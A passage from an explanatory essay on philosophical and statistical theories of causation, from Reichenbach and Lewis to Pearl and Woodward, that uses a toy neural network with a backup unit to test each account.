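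The sum runs over all contexts B. With stone size as the only background factor, this is the calculation that reversed the kidney-stone result. Ellery Eells preferred to say that smoking has mixed effects in the whole population and is a positive cause among people without the gene. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) treats this as a dispute about how to use the word "cause", which seems right because both sides agree about who is at risk. But the average would be a poor guide for a carrier of the gene.

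All these theories concern type causation. Token causation is harder to explain in terms of probability. Suppose an atom has a 1% chance of decaying in the next minute, a neutron hits it and raises the chance to 99%, and it decays. The collision probably caused the decay, but the atom might have been about to decay anyway, and we can't tell from the probabilities which happened. Causes can also make their effects less likely. Kistler's example is francium-223, which almost always turns into radium-223 and then into radon-219. About six nuclei in 100,000 become astatine-219 instead, and only 3% of those go on to become radon-219. When one does, the radon came from the astatine, even though radon became much less likely once the astatine had formed.

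### Chains, forks and colliders

The American biologist Sewall Wright introduced a way of drawing causal assumptions in the 1920s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models*. Since the 1980s the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines have developed such drawings into a general method. A causal graph has one point for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. No path of arrows leads back to its starting point. Three variables in a row can form three patterns:

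- **Chain**, X → Y → Z: smoking, tar, cancer.
- **Fork**, X ← Y → Z: barometer, air pressure, storm.
- **Collider**, X → Y ← Z: two causes of one effect.

The least familiar structure is the collider, an effect shared by two causes. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, and a bell rings if at least one lands heads. The tosses are independent, but when the bell rings, the first coin is certain to be heads if the second is tails, and has only an even chance of being heads if the second is heads. Looking only at cases where the bell rang therefore makes the coins correlate. So a statistician who holds everything fixed to be safe can create a misleading correlation as well as remove one.

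Researchers connect causal graphs to data by assuming the causal Markov condition, under which a variable is independent of everything except its own effects, given the values of its direct causes. The condition developed from Reichenbach's principle. It can fail if the variables are too crude. For instance, "small" and "large" may not capture everything about a stone that influenced the doctors' choice of treatment, so some confounding may remain in each half of the table.

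Under the Markov condition, the probability of any combination of values is a product with one factor for each variable, namely its probability given its direct causes. For the chain and the fork, the products are

- Chain: P(x) × P(y | x) × P(z | y)
- Fork: P(y) × P(x | y) × P(z | y)

P(x) × P(y | x) and P(y) × P(x | y) both equal the probability of x and y together, so any set of probabilities that fits the chain X → Y → Z also fits the fork X ← Y → Z. In both, X and Z are correlated, and the correlation disappears once Y is known. We therefore cannot determine from observing these three variables, however many times, whether Y passes on the influence of X or causes X. The backward chain X ← Y ← Z fits the same probabilities equally well.

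With a collider, by contrast, X and Z are independent overall but become dependent among cases with the same Y. Reichenbach had hoped to infer the direction of causation from forks, but colliders turned out to be the useful pattern, and many programs that infer graphs from data work by searching for them. Pearl proved in 1988 that probabilities and the time order of events together determine a single graph, provided that no common cause is missing, the graph has no superfluous arrows, and every combination of values has some chance of occurring. Where such conditions fail, the graph is usually ambiguous. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, start from the fact that observational data are generally compatible with several graphs, and work out which experiments are still worth trying.

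### Influences that cancel

Under the Markov condition, variables with no causal connection do not correlate. Inferring that uncorrelated variables have no causal connection requires assuming faithfulness as well, meaning that the only independences in the data are those the graph implies.

The faithfulness assumption fails when causal influences cancel out. Birth control pills can promote thrombosis, a blood-clotting condition, through a chemical in the blood. They also prevent pregnancy, which can also cause thrombosis. Suppose the pill causes two extra cases per 10,000 women through the chemical and averts two by preventing pregnancy. Women on the pill would then have the same rate of thrombosis as other women, and a researcher who assumed faithfulness would conclude that the pill has no causal connection to thrombosis.

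The usual defence is that an exact balance would be a very unlikely coincidence. *Graphical Causal Models* compares it to an "elaborate conspiracy" among the probabilities, which almost any change would destroy. This is persuasive for the pill, but much less so for systems that evolution or engineers have built to keep something constant. Hot weather warms an animal's body directly and also triggers sweating, which cools it. If the cooling works well, body temperature hardly varies with the weather, and measurements of limited precision may show no correlation. Cartwright and Holly Andersen argue that failures of faithfulness are widespread for reasons like this.

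### What a coin toss does

Confounders that nobody has thought of cannot go into a table. Random assignment deals with them anyway. If a coin decides which operation each patient has, stone size no longer influences the choice, and neither does the surgeon's experience or anything else about the patient. On the graph, every arrow into "treatment" disappears except the one from the coin. The two groups will have about the same share of large stones, with differences due only to chance, which shrink as the trial grows. A difference in success between large groups must then come from the treatment. (Pearl writes do(C) for setting C from outside in this way, to distinguish it from merely observing C.)

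Park and Lee give an example of badly misleading records. A clinic gives the "old people's treatment" to the oldest fifth of its patients and the "standard treatment" to everyone else. The old people's treatment would cure the youngest 40% of all patients, and the standard treatment, in one version of the example, would cure only the youngest 30%. In the clinic's records, the old people's treatment has cured nobody, while the standard treatment has cured 37.5% of those who took it. With random assignment, the rates would be 40% for the old people's treatment and 30% for the standard one. Dividing the records by age would not help, because no two patients of the same age received different treatments.

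Randomised trials also have limits. Nobody could make a random half of a town smoke for thirty years. A trial measures an average of the kind Dupré described, so it could miss his rare gene. It also relies on the Markov condition, without which a correlation might remain after randomisation and have no causal source.

### The correlational test of the example network

The example network is an easy case for correlation because its record is complete and free of noise. We assume that the input x is 0 in half of the runs and 1 in the other half, and compare each hidden unit with the output y. The standard correlation coefficient divides the covariance of two variables by the product of their standard deviations. For a and y, the covariance is 1/2 − (1/2 × 1/2) = 1/4 and each standard deviation is 1/2, so the correlation is 1, the maximum.

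| Unit | P(y = 1) when the unit is 1 | P(y = 1) when the unit is 0 | Correlation with y | Role in the equations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | feeds d and c |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | none |
| d | 1 | 0 | 1 | feeds y |
| c | never happens | 1/2 | undefined | backup for a |

The test picks out a, b and d equally, although b has no effect on anything. It cannot assess c, because c's standard deviation is zero.

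The input x screens off b from y, as it should, but it also screens off a and d. Once we know x we know y, so no unit can add information. By Reichenbach and Suppes's definition, the input is therefore a cause of the output and none of the hidden units is. Cartwright's version requires comparing a = 1 with a = 0 while x is held at 1, but the record contains no run with x = 1 and a = 0.

The value of c stays the same whether x is 0 or 1, even though x affects it, which is a failure of faithfulness. Raising x from 0 to 1 raises c by 1 through their direct connection and lowers it by 1 through a, much as hot weather warms an animal but also cools it by making it sweat. The two effects cancel exactly because the weights are 1 and −1, not because of chance in the data. Pearl's theorem doesn't apply either, even if the order of the layers is known, because it requires every combination of values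 to occur sometimes. Here a and b are never different, and c is never 1. More runs would only repeat the same two rows. To see what happens when x is 1 and a is 0, someone has to change a directly inside the network.

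## Counterfactuals, processes and backup causes

A claim about what the example network would output if x were 1 and a were 0 is a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened had something been different. Hume remarked that without the cause the effect would never have existed, but for two centuries hardly any philosopher built on this. Counterfactuals are about things that never happened, so it was unclear what could make one true.

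### Lewis's theory of 1973

David Lewis's *Causation* (1973) explains counterfactuals using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. The more a world resembles ours, the closer it is. "If A had happened, C would have happened" is true if some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but without C. (It is also trivially true if A is impossible.) Lewis gave no formula for closeness. He thought people can weigh the similarities between worlds much as they judge how alike two people are. This leaves some vagueness, but he believed causal claims are vague too.

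Lewis preferred to say that if a barometer had read higher than it did, the barometer would have been faulty, rather than that the air pressure would have been higher, because a fault in one delicate instrument is a smaller departure from our world than different weather. More generally, the closest world without some event normally shares our past until just before that event, then diverges through a small "miracle", a local violation of our laws of nature. So when we test for causes, we may not use backtracking, which means reasoning backwards from a missing event to a missing cause.

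Lewis could then define causal dependence. If c and e are distinct events that both happened, e causally depends on c when e would not have happened without c. "Distinct" rules out events that overlap. Nobody can write "Larry" without writing "rr", but neither act causes the other.

The storm does not depend on the barometer, because the pressure would still have dropped if the reading had been different. In the example network, the output does not depend on unit b either. If b had been 0, x would still have been 1, and so would the output. The regularities and correlations in the table were not enough to distinguish b from a.

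Lewis tried to explain why causes come before their effects, rather than stipulate that they do. He argued that in our world it is easier to change the future than the past. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, Gretta cracks an egg at eight o'clock and fries it. One small miracle, or violation of physical law, just before eight would have stopped her. Lewis thought that removing the cracking while keeping everything afterwards as it was would take many miracles, one for the shell in the bin, another for her memory, and so on. Elga replied that one is enough. If we move a few molecules at 8:05 and trace events backwards from there, the egg lies rotting in the pan instead of leaping back into its shell. That history is extremely improbable, but apart from the one miracle it breaks no law. This is a serious objection, and many later accounts of the direction of causation appeal to statistical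 physics or to human agency instead.

### The assassins and the example network

Some causes have backups, so an effect need not depend on its cause. Suppose two assassins aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him. Her partner sees her pull the trigger and holds his fire, but he would have fired if she had not. Her shot caused the death, although the dictator would have died without it. Philosophers call this preemption, where one cause brings about the effect and a backup would have done so in its absence.

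Philosophers often draw such cases as neuron diagrams. Each neuron either fires or does not. An arrow (→) makes the next neuron fire, and an inhibitory link (⊣) prevents it from firing:

- shooter pulls trigger → shooter's bullet flies → dictator dies
- partner takes aim → partner's bullet flies → dictator dies
- shooter pulls trigger ⊣ partner's bullet flies

Lewis was using these diagrams in 1986, long before researchers began testing trained networks for causes. Despite their name, the diagrams were not invented to study brains or such networks.

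His solution was to define causation by chains of actual events in which each event depends on the one before. On this definition, c is a cause of e if a chain leads from c to e. Once the shooter's bullet is in the air, her partner has given up, so the death depends on the bullet. The bullet depends on her pulling the trigger, so pulling the trigger is a cause of the death. No chain leads to the death from her partner's aim.

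The solution works only if backtracking is banned. Lewis held that if there had been no bullet, she would still have pulled the trigger, and the bullet would somehow have failed to appear. If backtracking were allowed, someone could argue that without the bullet she would not have pulled the trigger, so her partner would have fired, and the death would not depend on the bullet.

The example network has the same pattern. Unit a corresponds to the trigger, d to the shooter's bullet and c to her partner's. Setting a unit by hand does the work of the miracle. With x at 1, the equations give:

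| Change | a | b | d | c | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set a to 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Set b to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set d to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a is 0, c computes ReLU(1 − 0) = 1 and replaces what d no longer supplies. The output therefore does not depend on a. But it does depend on d, because setting d to 0 leaves a at 1, and a keeps c at 0. Since d depends on a, there is a chain from a through d to y, and Lewis's theory counts a as a cause. A researcher who switched off single units and watched only the output would put a in the same class as b. (Real language models contain backup components too.)

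### Late preemption, trumping and overdetermination

Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle stood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains why chains don't help here. The shattering does not depend on Suzy's throw, or on any later stage of her rock's flight, because Billy's rock is still on its way when the bottle breaks and would have shattered it anyway. This is late preemption, whereas the assassins are a case of early preemption, since the partner drops out before the dictator dies.

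One might reply that without Suzy the bottle would have shattered a moment later, and that this would have been a different shattering. Sometimes such a reply is right. The Australian outlaw Ned Kelly would have died eventually even if nobody had hanged him, but he would have died a different death. But applying this reasoning to every case counts too many things as causes. If a poison works more slowly on a full stomach, the victim's dinner affects when and how he dies, so it would count as a cause of his death.

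In 1986 Lewis cautiously suggested looking at the process from Suzy's throw to the shattering. Without Billy, the process would be the same, but the shattering would depend on her throw. So her throw should count as a cause in both cases. He called this quasi-dependence.

Lewis, in *Causation as Influence* (2004), called quasi-dependence "a bad idea" and gave five reasons. One comes from Jonathan Schaffer's cases of trumping. A major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!", and the soldiers advance. They obey the higher rank, so the major's order is the cause, though either order alone would have been enough. The process that starts with the sergeant's shout may run uninterrupted, and it may be just like the process in a case where he shouts alone and the soldiers obey him. If so, quasi-dependence wrongly counts his order as a cause.

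Lewis's new theory replaced dependence with influence. An alteration of an event is a version of it, or a near substitute, that differs slightly in time or manner. Event c influences event e if a substantial range of "not-too-distant" alterations of c would have led to alterations of e, at least some of them different from one another. Event c causes e if a chain of influence runs from c to e. Lewis compared the test to wiggling the parts of an unfamiliar machine to see what else wiggles. If Suzy's rock had been heavier or aimed at the bottle's neck, the bottle would have shattered differently, but the same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. Likewise, the major's order influenced the soldiers, because they would have retreated if he had shouted "Retreat!"

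How distant is "not too distant"? If Billy had thrown early enough, his rock would have shattered the bottle, so Lewis has to rule out that alteration while admitting similar ones for Suzy. The example network makes the difficulty exact. With x at 1,

y = a + ReLU(1 − a) = max(a, 1)

Lowering a from 1 to 0.5, or to 0, leaves the output at 1, but raising it to 2 raises the output to 2. Whether a directly influences y therefore depends on whether 2 counts as close to 1, and neither input ever produces an a above 1. (There is still a chain of influence through d.)

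The influence account also counts as causes some things that many people would reject. In a case from Jonathan Bennett, December rain delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain influences the fire, but on the common-sense view it caused only the delay. Lewis accepted delayers as causes. He even counted the doctors who kept Ned Kelly alive by treating his wounds among the causes of his later death by hanging.

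Lewis's theory also needed chains of influence. He considered a neuroscientist who would take over Jones's brain if she foresaw that Jones was going to depart from her plan. She foresees no departure, so she does nothing. Jones's initial brain state causes his behaviour but doesn't directly influence it, because any other initial state would have led to the same behaviour. Lewis found a two-step chain. The initial state influences Jones's brain state just before he acts, when it is too late for the neuroscientist to interfere, and that later state influences his behaviour. Jovanović (2025), in *Frankfurt style counterexamples to influence theory of causation*, argues that a case devised by Ned Hall lacks suitable intermediate steps, and so counts more heavily against the theory than a similar case from Schaffer.

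An effect is overdetermined when two or more causes act together and each alone would have been enough to produce it. In an example from Dyrkolbotn's *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), Jane and Julie each give Bob a lethal dose of poison. His death depends on neither dose, because he would have died if either one had been missing. Lewis set such cases aside because he had no firm opinion about whether each event is a cause or only the two together are, but Dyrkolbotn thinks Jane and Julie are plainly both causes.

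Unequal doses are harder. If Jane gives half a lethal dose and Julie a whole one, Jane is a cause under some definitions but not under others, including Joseph Halpern's latest. Excluding her seems reasonable if she gave 1% of a lethal dose but not if she gave 99%, and there is no obvious threshold in between. Dyrkolbotn recommends counting anything that contributes to the outcome as a cause, which would include Jane in both cases.

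### The hiker and the boulder

Chains of dependence give the right answer about unit a, but they give odd answers in other cases. In one of Hall's examples, a boulder comes loose above a hiker, who sees it, ducks and walks on unharmed. His ducking depends on the boulder, since he would not have ducked without it. His survival depends on his ducking, because by then the boulder is heading for him. It follows that the boulder caused him to survive. Most people find this absurd, because the boulder only endangered him.

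Chains give this result because they make causation transitive, meaning that if c causes d and d causes e, then c causes e. McHugh (2020), in *Analysing Causation*, quotes Hall's remark that transitivity "seems to many a bedrock datum". Lewis defended it even for cases like the hiker's. He thought people confuse what boulders generally do to hikers with what this one did. Historians trace chains of events over decades and conclude that the first led to the last, without asking whether the last would have happened anyway. He also argued that anyone who accepts preemption already agrees that an effect can have a cause it does not depend on, so the fact that the hiker would have survived without the boulder is no objection.

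That reply is stronger than it looks. Hall showed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that early preemption and cases like the hiker's can have exactly the same equations. The example network fits beside them:

| Assassins | Hiker | Example network, x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shooter pulls the trigger | Boulder falls | a |
| Her bullet flies if she pulls it | Hiker ducks if it falls | d = a |
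| Her partner's bullet flies if she does not | The path stays clear if it does not | c = ReLU(1 − a) |
| Dictator dies if either bullet flies | Hiker survives if he ducks or the path is clear | y = d + c |

A theory that uses only the equations and the actual values must treat all three cases alike, so if the trigger caused the death and a caused the output, the boulder caused the survival. Denying only the last claim requires some further difference between the cases.

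Some counterfactual theories handle preemption without relying on chains of dependence. Halpern and Judea Pearl, for example, hold the backup cause at its actual value when testing whether the effect depends on the cause. But Andreas and Günther (2022) argue that the strategy sophisticated counterfactual theories use to solve preemption and overdetermination gives wrong results in one case of double prevention and in cases of switching, where an event changes only the route to an outcome. Their own analysis is meant to avoid this problem.

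### Causes as physical processes

Perhaps the difference between Suzy and Billy is that her rock hit the bottle and his did not, regardless of what would have happened otherwise. Process theories start from such physical connections. The American philosopher Wesley Salmon, developing an idea of Reichenbach's, distinguished causal processes from mere appearances by whether they can carry a mark. Suppose a spotlight turns in the middle of a round room. Its beam is a causal process, because a piece of red glass placed in it turns the light red from there to the wall. The spot moving along the wall is not a causal process, because red film held against the wall turns the spot red only at that place, and it is white again a moment later.

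Salmon wanted a theory without counterfactuals, but his test relies on one: a beam that nobody marks can still be able to carry a mark, so the test depends on what would happen if someone marked it. Lewis therefore treated mark transmission as a special case of influence. The Australian philosopher Phil Dowe proposed a replacement in 1992, and Salmon adopted a version of it. Dowe's theory uses conserved quantities, such as energy, momentum and electric charge, whose total stays the same in a closed system. He defines a causal process as the path through space and time of an object that has a conserved quantity, and a causal interaction as a meeting of such paths in which the objects exchange a conserved quantity. Late preemption, which took Lewis three attempts, is no longer a problem, because Suzy's rock passes momentum to the bottle and Billy's does not.

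Prevention is a problem for theories that require a physical process to connect cause and effect. Suppose James Bond shoots down a missile over the Atlantic, and a villain thousands of miles away survives. Bond saved him, but no energy or momentum travelled from Bond to the villain. Dowe accepted that prevention is therefore not strictly causation, but a separate relation that can be defined partly in terms of causation.

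This is harder to accept for double prevention, in which one event prevents another that would have prevented a third. In one of Hall's examples, an escort pilot shoots down an enemy fighter that would have shot down a bomber, and the bomber destroys its target. The destruction depends on the pilot's action, but no process connects the two.

Schaffer showed how common this is. When Pam fires a rock through a window with a catapult, her hand may only release a catch that was stopping the arm from moving. She put none of her own energy into the rock, but it sounds wrong to say that she did not break the window. Jerrold Aronson had accepted a similar conclusion in 1971, saying that releasing a catch merely enables a spring to move a weight. In *Two Concepts of Double Prevention*, Skow (2023) looks for a middle position by dividing double prevention into two kinds. Skow argues that the familiar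 theoretical arguments against counting double prevention as causation work only against one kind, "blocking" double prevention.

The presence of a process also doesn't always settle whether an event is a cause. Suppose a lamp has two bulbs, and a switch sends the current to one or the other. Filipa flips the switch from left to right, Phoebe turns on the power, and the right bulb lights the room. If both bulbs work, Filipa seems to have made no difference to whether the room is lit, but if the left bulb is broken, she seems to be one of the causes. The process from her hand to the light is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what would have happened if she had left the switch alone.

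Hall concluded in *Two Concepts of Causation* that "cause" covers two relations, dependence and production. In production, one event helps to bring about another. The escort pilot's shot is a cause only in the sense of dependence, and Suzy's throw only in the sense of production. Kistler also keeps both approaches, but uses causal models for types of event and processes for particular events.

For neural networks, dependence is the more useful relation. A unit with a negative weight can keep another unit at zero, as a does to c, and a chain of two such connections is double prevention. Conserved quantities also belong to the hardware, whereas the dependence would remain if someone worked through the example network's equations with a pencil. Changing d would still change y, and changing b would not.

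### Mechanisms

Biologists usually explain how one nerve cell signals to the next by describing parts and what they do, rather than by tracing momentum. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver analysed this kind of explanation in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000). They defined a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to an end condition. At a synapse, the gap between two nerve cells, the entities include a chemical messenger and its receptors, and the activities include releasing, diffusing and binding. The organisation includes where the parts are and the order in which they act.

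A list of parts is therefore not a mechanism, nor is a set of correlations between them. The definition also ties a mechanism to something it does. If the example network's task is to copy x to y, the mechanism in an ordinary run consists of a, d and y with their connections, and unit b contributes nothing. Unit c belongs to the mechanism if we want to explain how the output survives the loss of a.

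But the definition does not explain what causation is, since binding and releasing are already ways of causing something and "produce" is a causal word. Machamer, Darden and Craver were describing how scientists explain things, so they could take particular kinds of causing for granted. A reader who doubts whether an activity produced an outcome still needs a test, and an obvious one is to compare what happens with and without the activity.

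### Contrasts and background conditions

Any such comparison requires an alternative. Schaffer proposed in 2005 that causation relates four things rather than two: c rather than c* causes e rather than e*. Smoking a pack a day rather than nothing may have caused Paul's cancer, but smoking one pack rather than two did not. The alternative to the effect matters too. Adam's hunger caused him to eat the apple rather than throw it away, but it did not cause him to eat the apple rather than the pear. In the example network, when x is 1, a being 1 rather than 2 makes y 1 rather than 2, but a being 1 rather than 0 makes no difference to y.

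Contrasts also explain why some causal chains are misleading. Suppose Jones throws potassium salts on a fire, which turns the flame purple, and the purple flame sets light to something nearby. Each step looks causal, but the salts did not cause the second fire. They made the flame purple rather than yellow, whereas the second fire started because there was a flame rather than none, so the effect in the first step is not the cause in the second.

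In the hiker's case, the contrasts seem to match. He ducked rather than walking upright because of the boulder, and he survived because he ducked rather than walking upright. Schaffer dealt with the lamp by holding that an event can occur in only one possible world. On that view, walking upright along a clear path is a different event from walking upright into the path of a boulder, so the hiker's causal chain breaks as well. But this relies on a notion of "event" that few people share.

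Even with the contrasts stated, an effect has many causes. A match lights because someone strikes it and because there is oxygen. Lewis called picking out one of these as *the* cause "invidious discrimination" and had nothing to say about how people do it. On his view, the oxygen is as much a cause as the striking, and scientists from a planet without oxygen might mention it first.

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that causes are abnormal and background conditions are normal. Suppose someone's flowers die because their gardener fails to water them. The flowers would have lived if the gardener had watered them, but also if the Queen had. Many people call the gardener's failure a cause but not the Queen's, apparently because only the gardener was supposed to water them. Lewis could reply that both failures are causes, but only the gardener's is worth mentioning. This keeps causation independent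 of human expectations, which matters if causal claims are to describe the world.

The assassins and the hiker are a problem for that reply. A falling boulder is as abnormal as a gunshot, so the abnormality of the cause does not explain why people accept the gunshot as a cause and reject the boulder. Those who reject the boulder also think it had nothing to do with the hiker's survival, so they aren't treating it as a background condition. Several philosophers, including Hall, have therefore built the distinction between normal and abnormal states into the theory of causation itself. In such a theory, being alive is the default state, so the dictator's death is a departure from the default and the hiker's survival is not. But the equations of the example network don't specify whether 0 or 1 is a unit's default, so anyone who applies such a theory to the network has to decide that separately.

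## Interventions, causal models and causal explanation

Lewis tested for a cause by imagining a small miracle that removed it, whereas experimenters actually remove or add the suspected cause and watch what happens. Several philosophers have thought that this practice shows what causation is. People can make a plant grow by watering it, so water is a cause of growth, but they can't bring on a storm by pushing down a barometer's needle, so the barometer does not cause storms.

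### Causes as means to an end

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright held in 1971 that "p causes q" means that I could bring about q if I could bring about p. Bringing something about sounds like causing it, which would make the definition circular. Von Wright replied that the connection between an action and its result is logical, not causal. For example, nobody has opened a window if it is still shut.

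Von Wright also had to deal with causes that nobody can produce, such as the eruption of Vesuvius that destroyed Pompeii. He divided the disaster into smaller events of kinds that people can bring about, like a stone hitting a man's head or a roof collapsing under a load. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the attraction between galaxies as a counterexample. This attraction resembles the fall of a stone because the same law of gravity governs both, and that resemblance has nothing to do with human action.

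In 1993 Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed that A causes B if and only if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. They thought this was not circular, because everyone knows from early childhood what it is like to achieve one thing by doing another. No agent could move the continental plates whose friction caused the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, so they pointed to the artificial plates that seismologists move in simulations. But a small model can leave out processes that matter only at full size. The simulation is a good guide to the earthquake only if the same causes operate in both, so the theory still relies on the notion of cause.

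Freedom is also the wrong requirement, because a free action can produce A, and B can reliably follow, without A causing B. If an experimenter checks the air pressure and freely chooses to set the barometer's needle by hand to match it, low readings will still precede storms. If a doctor freely gives patients a useless drug, they may recover because they expect to. The definition should instead specify where the change in A came from and how it could affect B. A natural event with the right history works as well as a human action, which is why scientists speak of natural experiments. Judea Pearl, James Woodward and others therefore dropped the agent from the definition and kept the change, which they call an intervention.

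### Structural causal models

To say exactly what an intervention changes, it helps to write down the system as a structural causal model. According to Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, such a model consists of:

- background variables, whose values come from outside the model
- the variables that the model is about
- an equation for each of these variables, which computes its value from its direct causes
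- a probability for each combination of background values.

The equations in a causal model work in only one direction. A model that computes a pendulum's period from its length does not imply that changing the period would change the length, even though we can solve the equation for either. Causal models therefore have the direction that Russell found missing from physics, but the modeller stipulates that direction and has to get it right.

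The intervention do(X = x) deletes the equation for X, puts X = x in its place and leaves all the other equations alone. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate this with two dice, U₁ and U₂. An observer sees only their sum and their difference:

X = U₁ + U₂

Y = U₁ − U₂

The dice show the same number one time in six. If the observer sees that the sum is 2, both dice must be ones, so P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1. Suppose instead that someone reports the sum as 2 whatever the dice show. The first equation becomes X = 2, while the second equation stays the same. The report doesn't affect the dice, so the difference is still zero one time in six, and P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) = 1/6.

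Their other example is an invented drug. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Of the resistant patients, 95% have high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Doctors see the blood pressure but not the resistance, and the drug goes to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of the rest. Resistant patients all survive with the drug, and 70% survive without it. The others all die if they take the drug, but 30% survive without it. For 10,000 patients, the numbers of survivors are:

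| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 2,150 of 2,150 | 245 of 350 |
| Not resistant | 0 of 750 | 2,025 of 6,750 |
| All | 2,150 of 2,900 (74%) | 2,270 of 7,100 (32%) |

The bottom row gives P(survival | drug) = 0.74 and P(survival | no drug) = 0.32. If a health official made everyone take the drug, only the 2,500 resistant patients would survive, so P(survival | do(drug)) = 0.25. If nobody took it, 70% of the resistant patients and 30% of the others would survive, which is 1,750 + 2,250 = 4,000 people, so P(survival | do(no drug)) = 0.40. The drug looks good in the records because most of the people who took it were resistant patients, whom it helps.

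The example network is already a structural causal model, with x as its background variable. When the network runs normally, the output is always 0 if b is observed to be 0, but intervening to set b to 0, written do(b = 0), leaves the output equal to x.

### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), his example of the lowest level, association, is that a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss. A shop can learn this from its receipts. The next level is intervention, which covers questions such as what would happen if the shop doubled its price. At the top are counterfactuals, questions about what would have happened in a case where something else did happen. The drug example has an answer at each level:

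| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How many of those who took the drug survived? | 74% |
| Intervention | How many would survive if everyone took it? | 25% |
| Counterfactual | How many of those who died without it would have lived with it? | 2% |

The last answer comes from the equations. Of the 4,830 people who died without the drug, only the 105 resistant ones would have survived with it. Of the 2,270 who survived without it, 2,025 would have died if they had taken it. No experiment could confirm these figures directly, because nobody can go back and treat the same patients differently.

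Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data from one level are almost never enough to answer questions at a higher level. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) restates the theorem as the claim that the models in which lower-level facts determine higher-level ones have measure zero, which means roughly that a model picked at random would have no chance of being one of them. Observational data, for example, do not determine what an intervention would do. The chain X → Y → Z and the fork X ← Y → Z can fit the same probabilities, but changing X changes Y only in the chain.

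The gap between interventions and counterfactuals is less familiar. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, explain that a randomised trial shows how patients do on average under each treatment, but not how many individuals the treatment helps or harms. Suppose half the patients given a drug survive, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may do nothing, or it may save half of the patients and kill the other half, who would have lived without it. A trial of any size would give the same results in either case, because no patient is in both groups. An extra assumption can decide between the two. For example, if we know that the drug never harms anyone, it cannot have helped anyone either.

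Assumptions can also let us infer the effects of an intervention from observations. Someone who knew that only blood pressure and chance influenced the doctors' choices could compare patients with the same blood pressure, weight the results as in the kidney-stone case, and get the correct figures of 25% and 40% from the hospital's records.

Bareinboim and colleagues note that anyone who knows all the equations can compute the answer at any level. People who have a neural network's weights know its equations, so their difficulty in explaining the network doesn't come from the theorem. Someone who can only type questions into a commercial chatbot can intervene on its input but not on its internals.

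### Woodward's conditions on an intervention

Pearl's do-operator sets a variable to a value without specifying what in the world could do this. Woodward's theory, which he set out in full in 2003, describes the process that makes the change. Let X be whether a patient takes a drug, Y whether the patient recovers, and I the process that decides who takes it, such as the toss of a coin. The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, which Woodward wrote, lists four conditions that I must meet to be an intervention on X with respect to Y:

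1. I is the only cause of X. Patients who buy the drug elsewhere break this condition.
2. I does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X. The placebo effect breaks it, because being given a pill raises patients' hopes whether or not the drug works.
3. I does not itself have a cause that affects Y by a route that bypasses X. A doctor who gives the drug to the healthiest patients, instead of tossing a coin, breaks this condition.
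4. I leaves the other causes of Y as they were, except those on the path from I through X to Y. Nurses who feed the treated patients better break this condition, and the second one as well.

X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or the probability of Y. The conditions do not mention people or their intentions.

These conditions describe an ideal, and real experiments can be useful without meeting all of them. Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines have studied "soft" interventions, which add an influence on X without removing the existing ones. If researchers give randomly chosen people extra income, those people keep their wages, so the first condition fails. But the extra income doesn't depend on the wages, so the researchers can still learn from its effects.

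Breaking the second condition is more serious. Philosophers call such a manipulation "fat-handed", since it is like pressing two piano keys with one thick finger. Suppose the input x in the example network is 1, and a researcher tests whether the output depends on unit a by changing x to 0. This turns a off and the output drops to 0, but it also disables the backup unit c, which x feeds directly. The drop therefore doesn't show that the output depends on a. If the researcher instead sets a to 0 and leaves x at 1, the output is still 1.

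Sometimes every physically possible manipulation is fat-handed. The moon causes the tides, but anything massive enough to move the moon would probably pull on the oceans as well. Woodward replies that an intervention need not be physically possible as long as a well-supported theory implies what would happen if it occurred, as Newton's theory does for the moon and tides.

It is hard to say what would happen if a raven were a kitten. Pearl's operation seems to apply here, since we can write an equation relating the kind of animal to its colour and then set the first variable. On Woodward's stricter reading, we have no coherent idea of changing a raven into a kitten, so being a raven does not cause blackness. Some people find this plainly wrong, while others think it is an advantage of the theory because it leads biologists to look for genes and pigments they could change. The statisticians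 Paul Holland and Donald Rubin have raised similar doubts about calling a person's race or gender a cause.

Pearl himself saw a limit: "If you wish to include the whole universe in the model, causality disappears". Nothing would be left outside the model to intervene on it. A trained network does not have this problem, because the researcher and the computer's other programs are outside it.

### The charge of circularity

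All four conditions rely on the idea of causation, so Woodward cannot define causation in non-causal terms, and he does not claim to. He argues that this circularity is harmless because we can find out whether X causes Y without already knowing the answer. We do need to know how the intervention I is related to X, to Y and to the other causes of Y. In a drug trial, for example, doctors can learn whether a drug works if they know enough about how they assigned it to patients.

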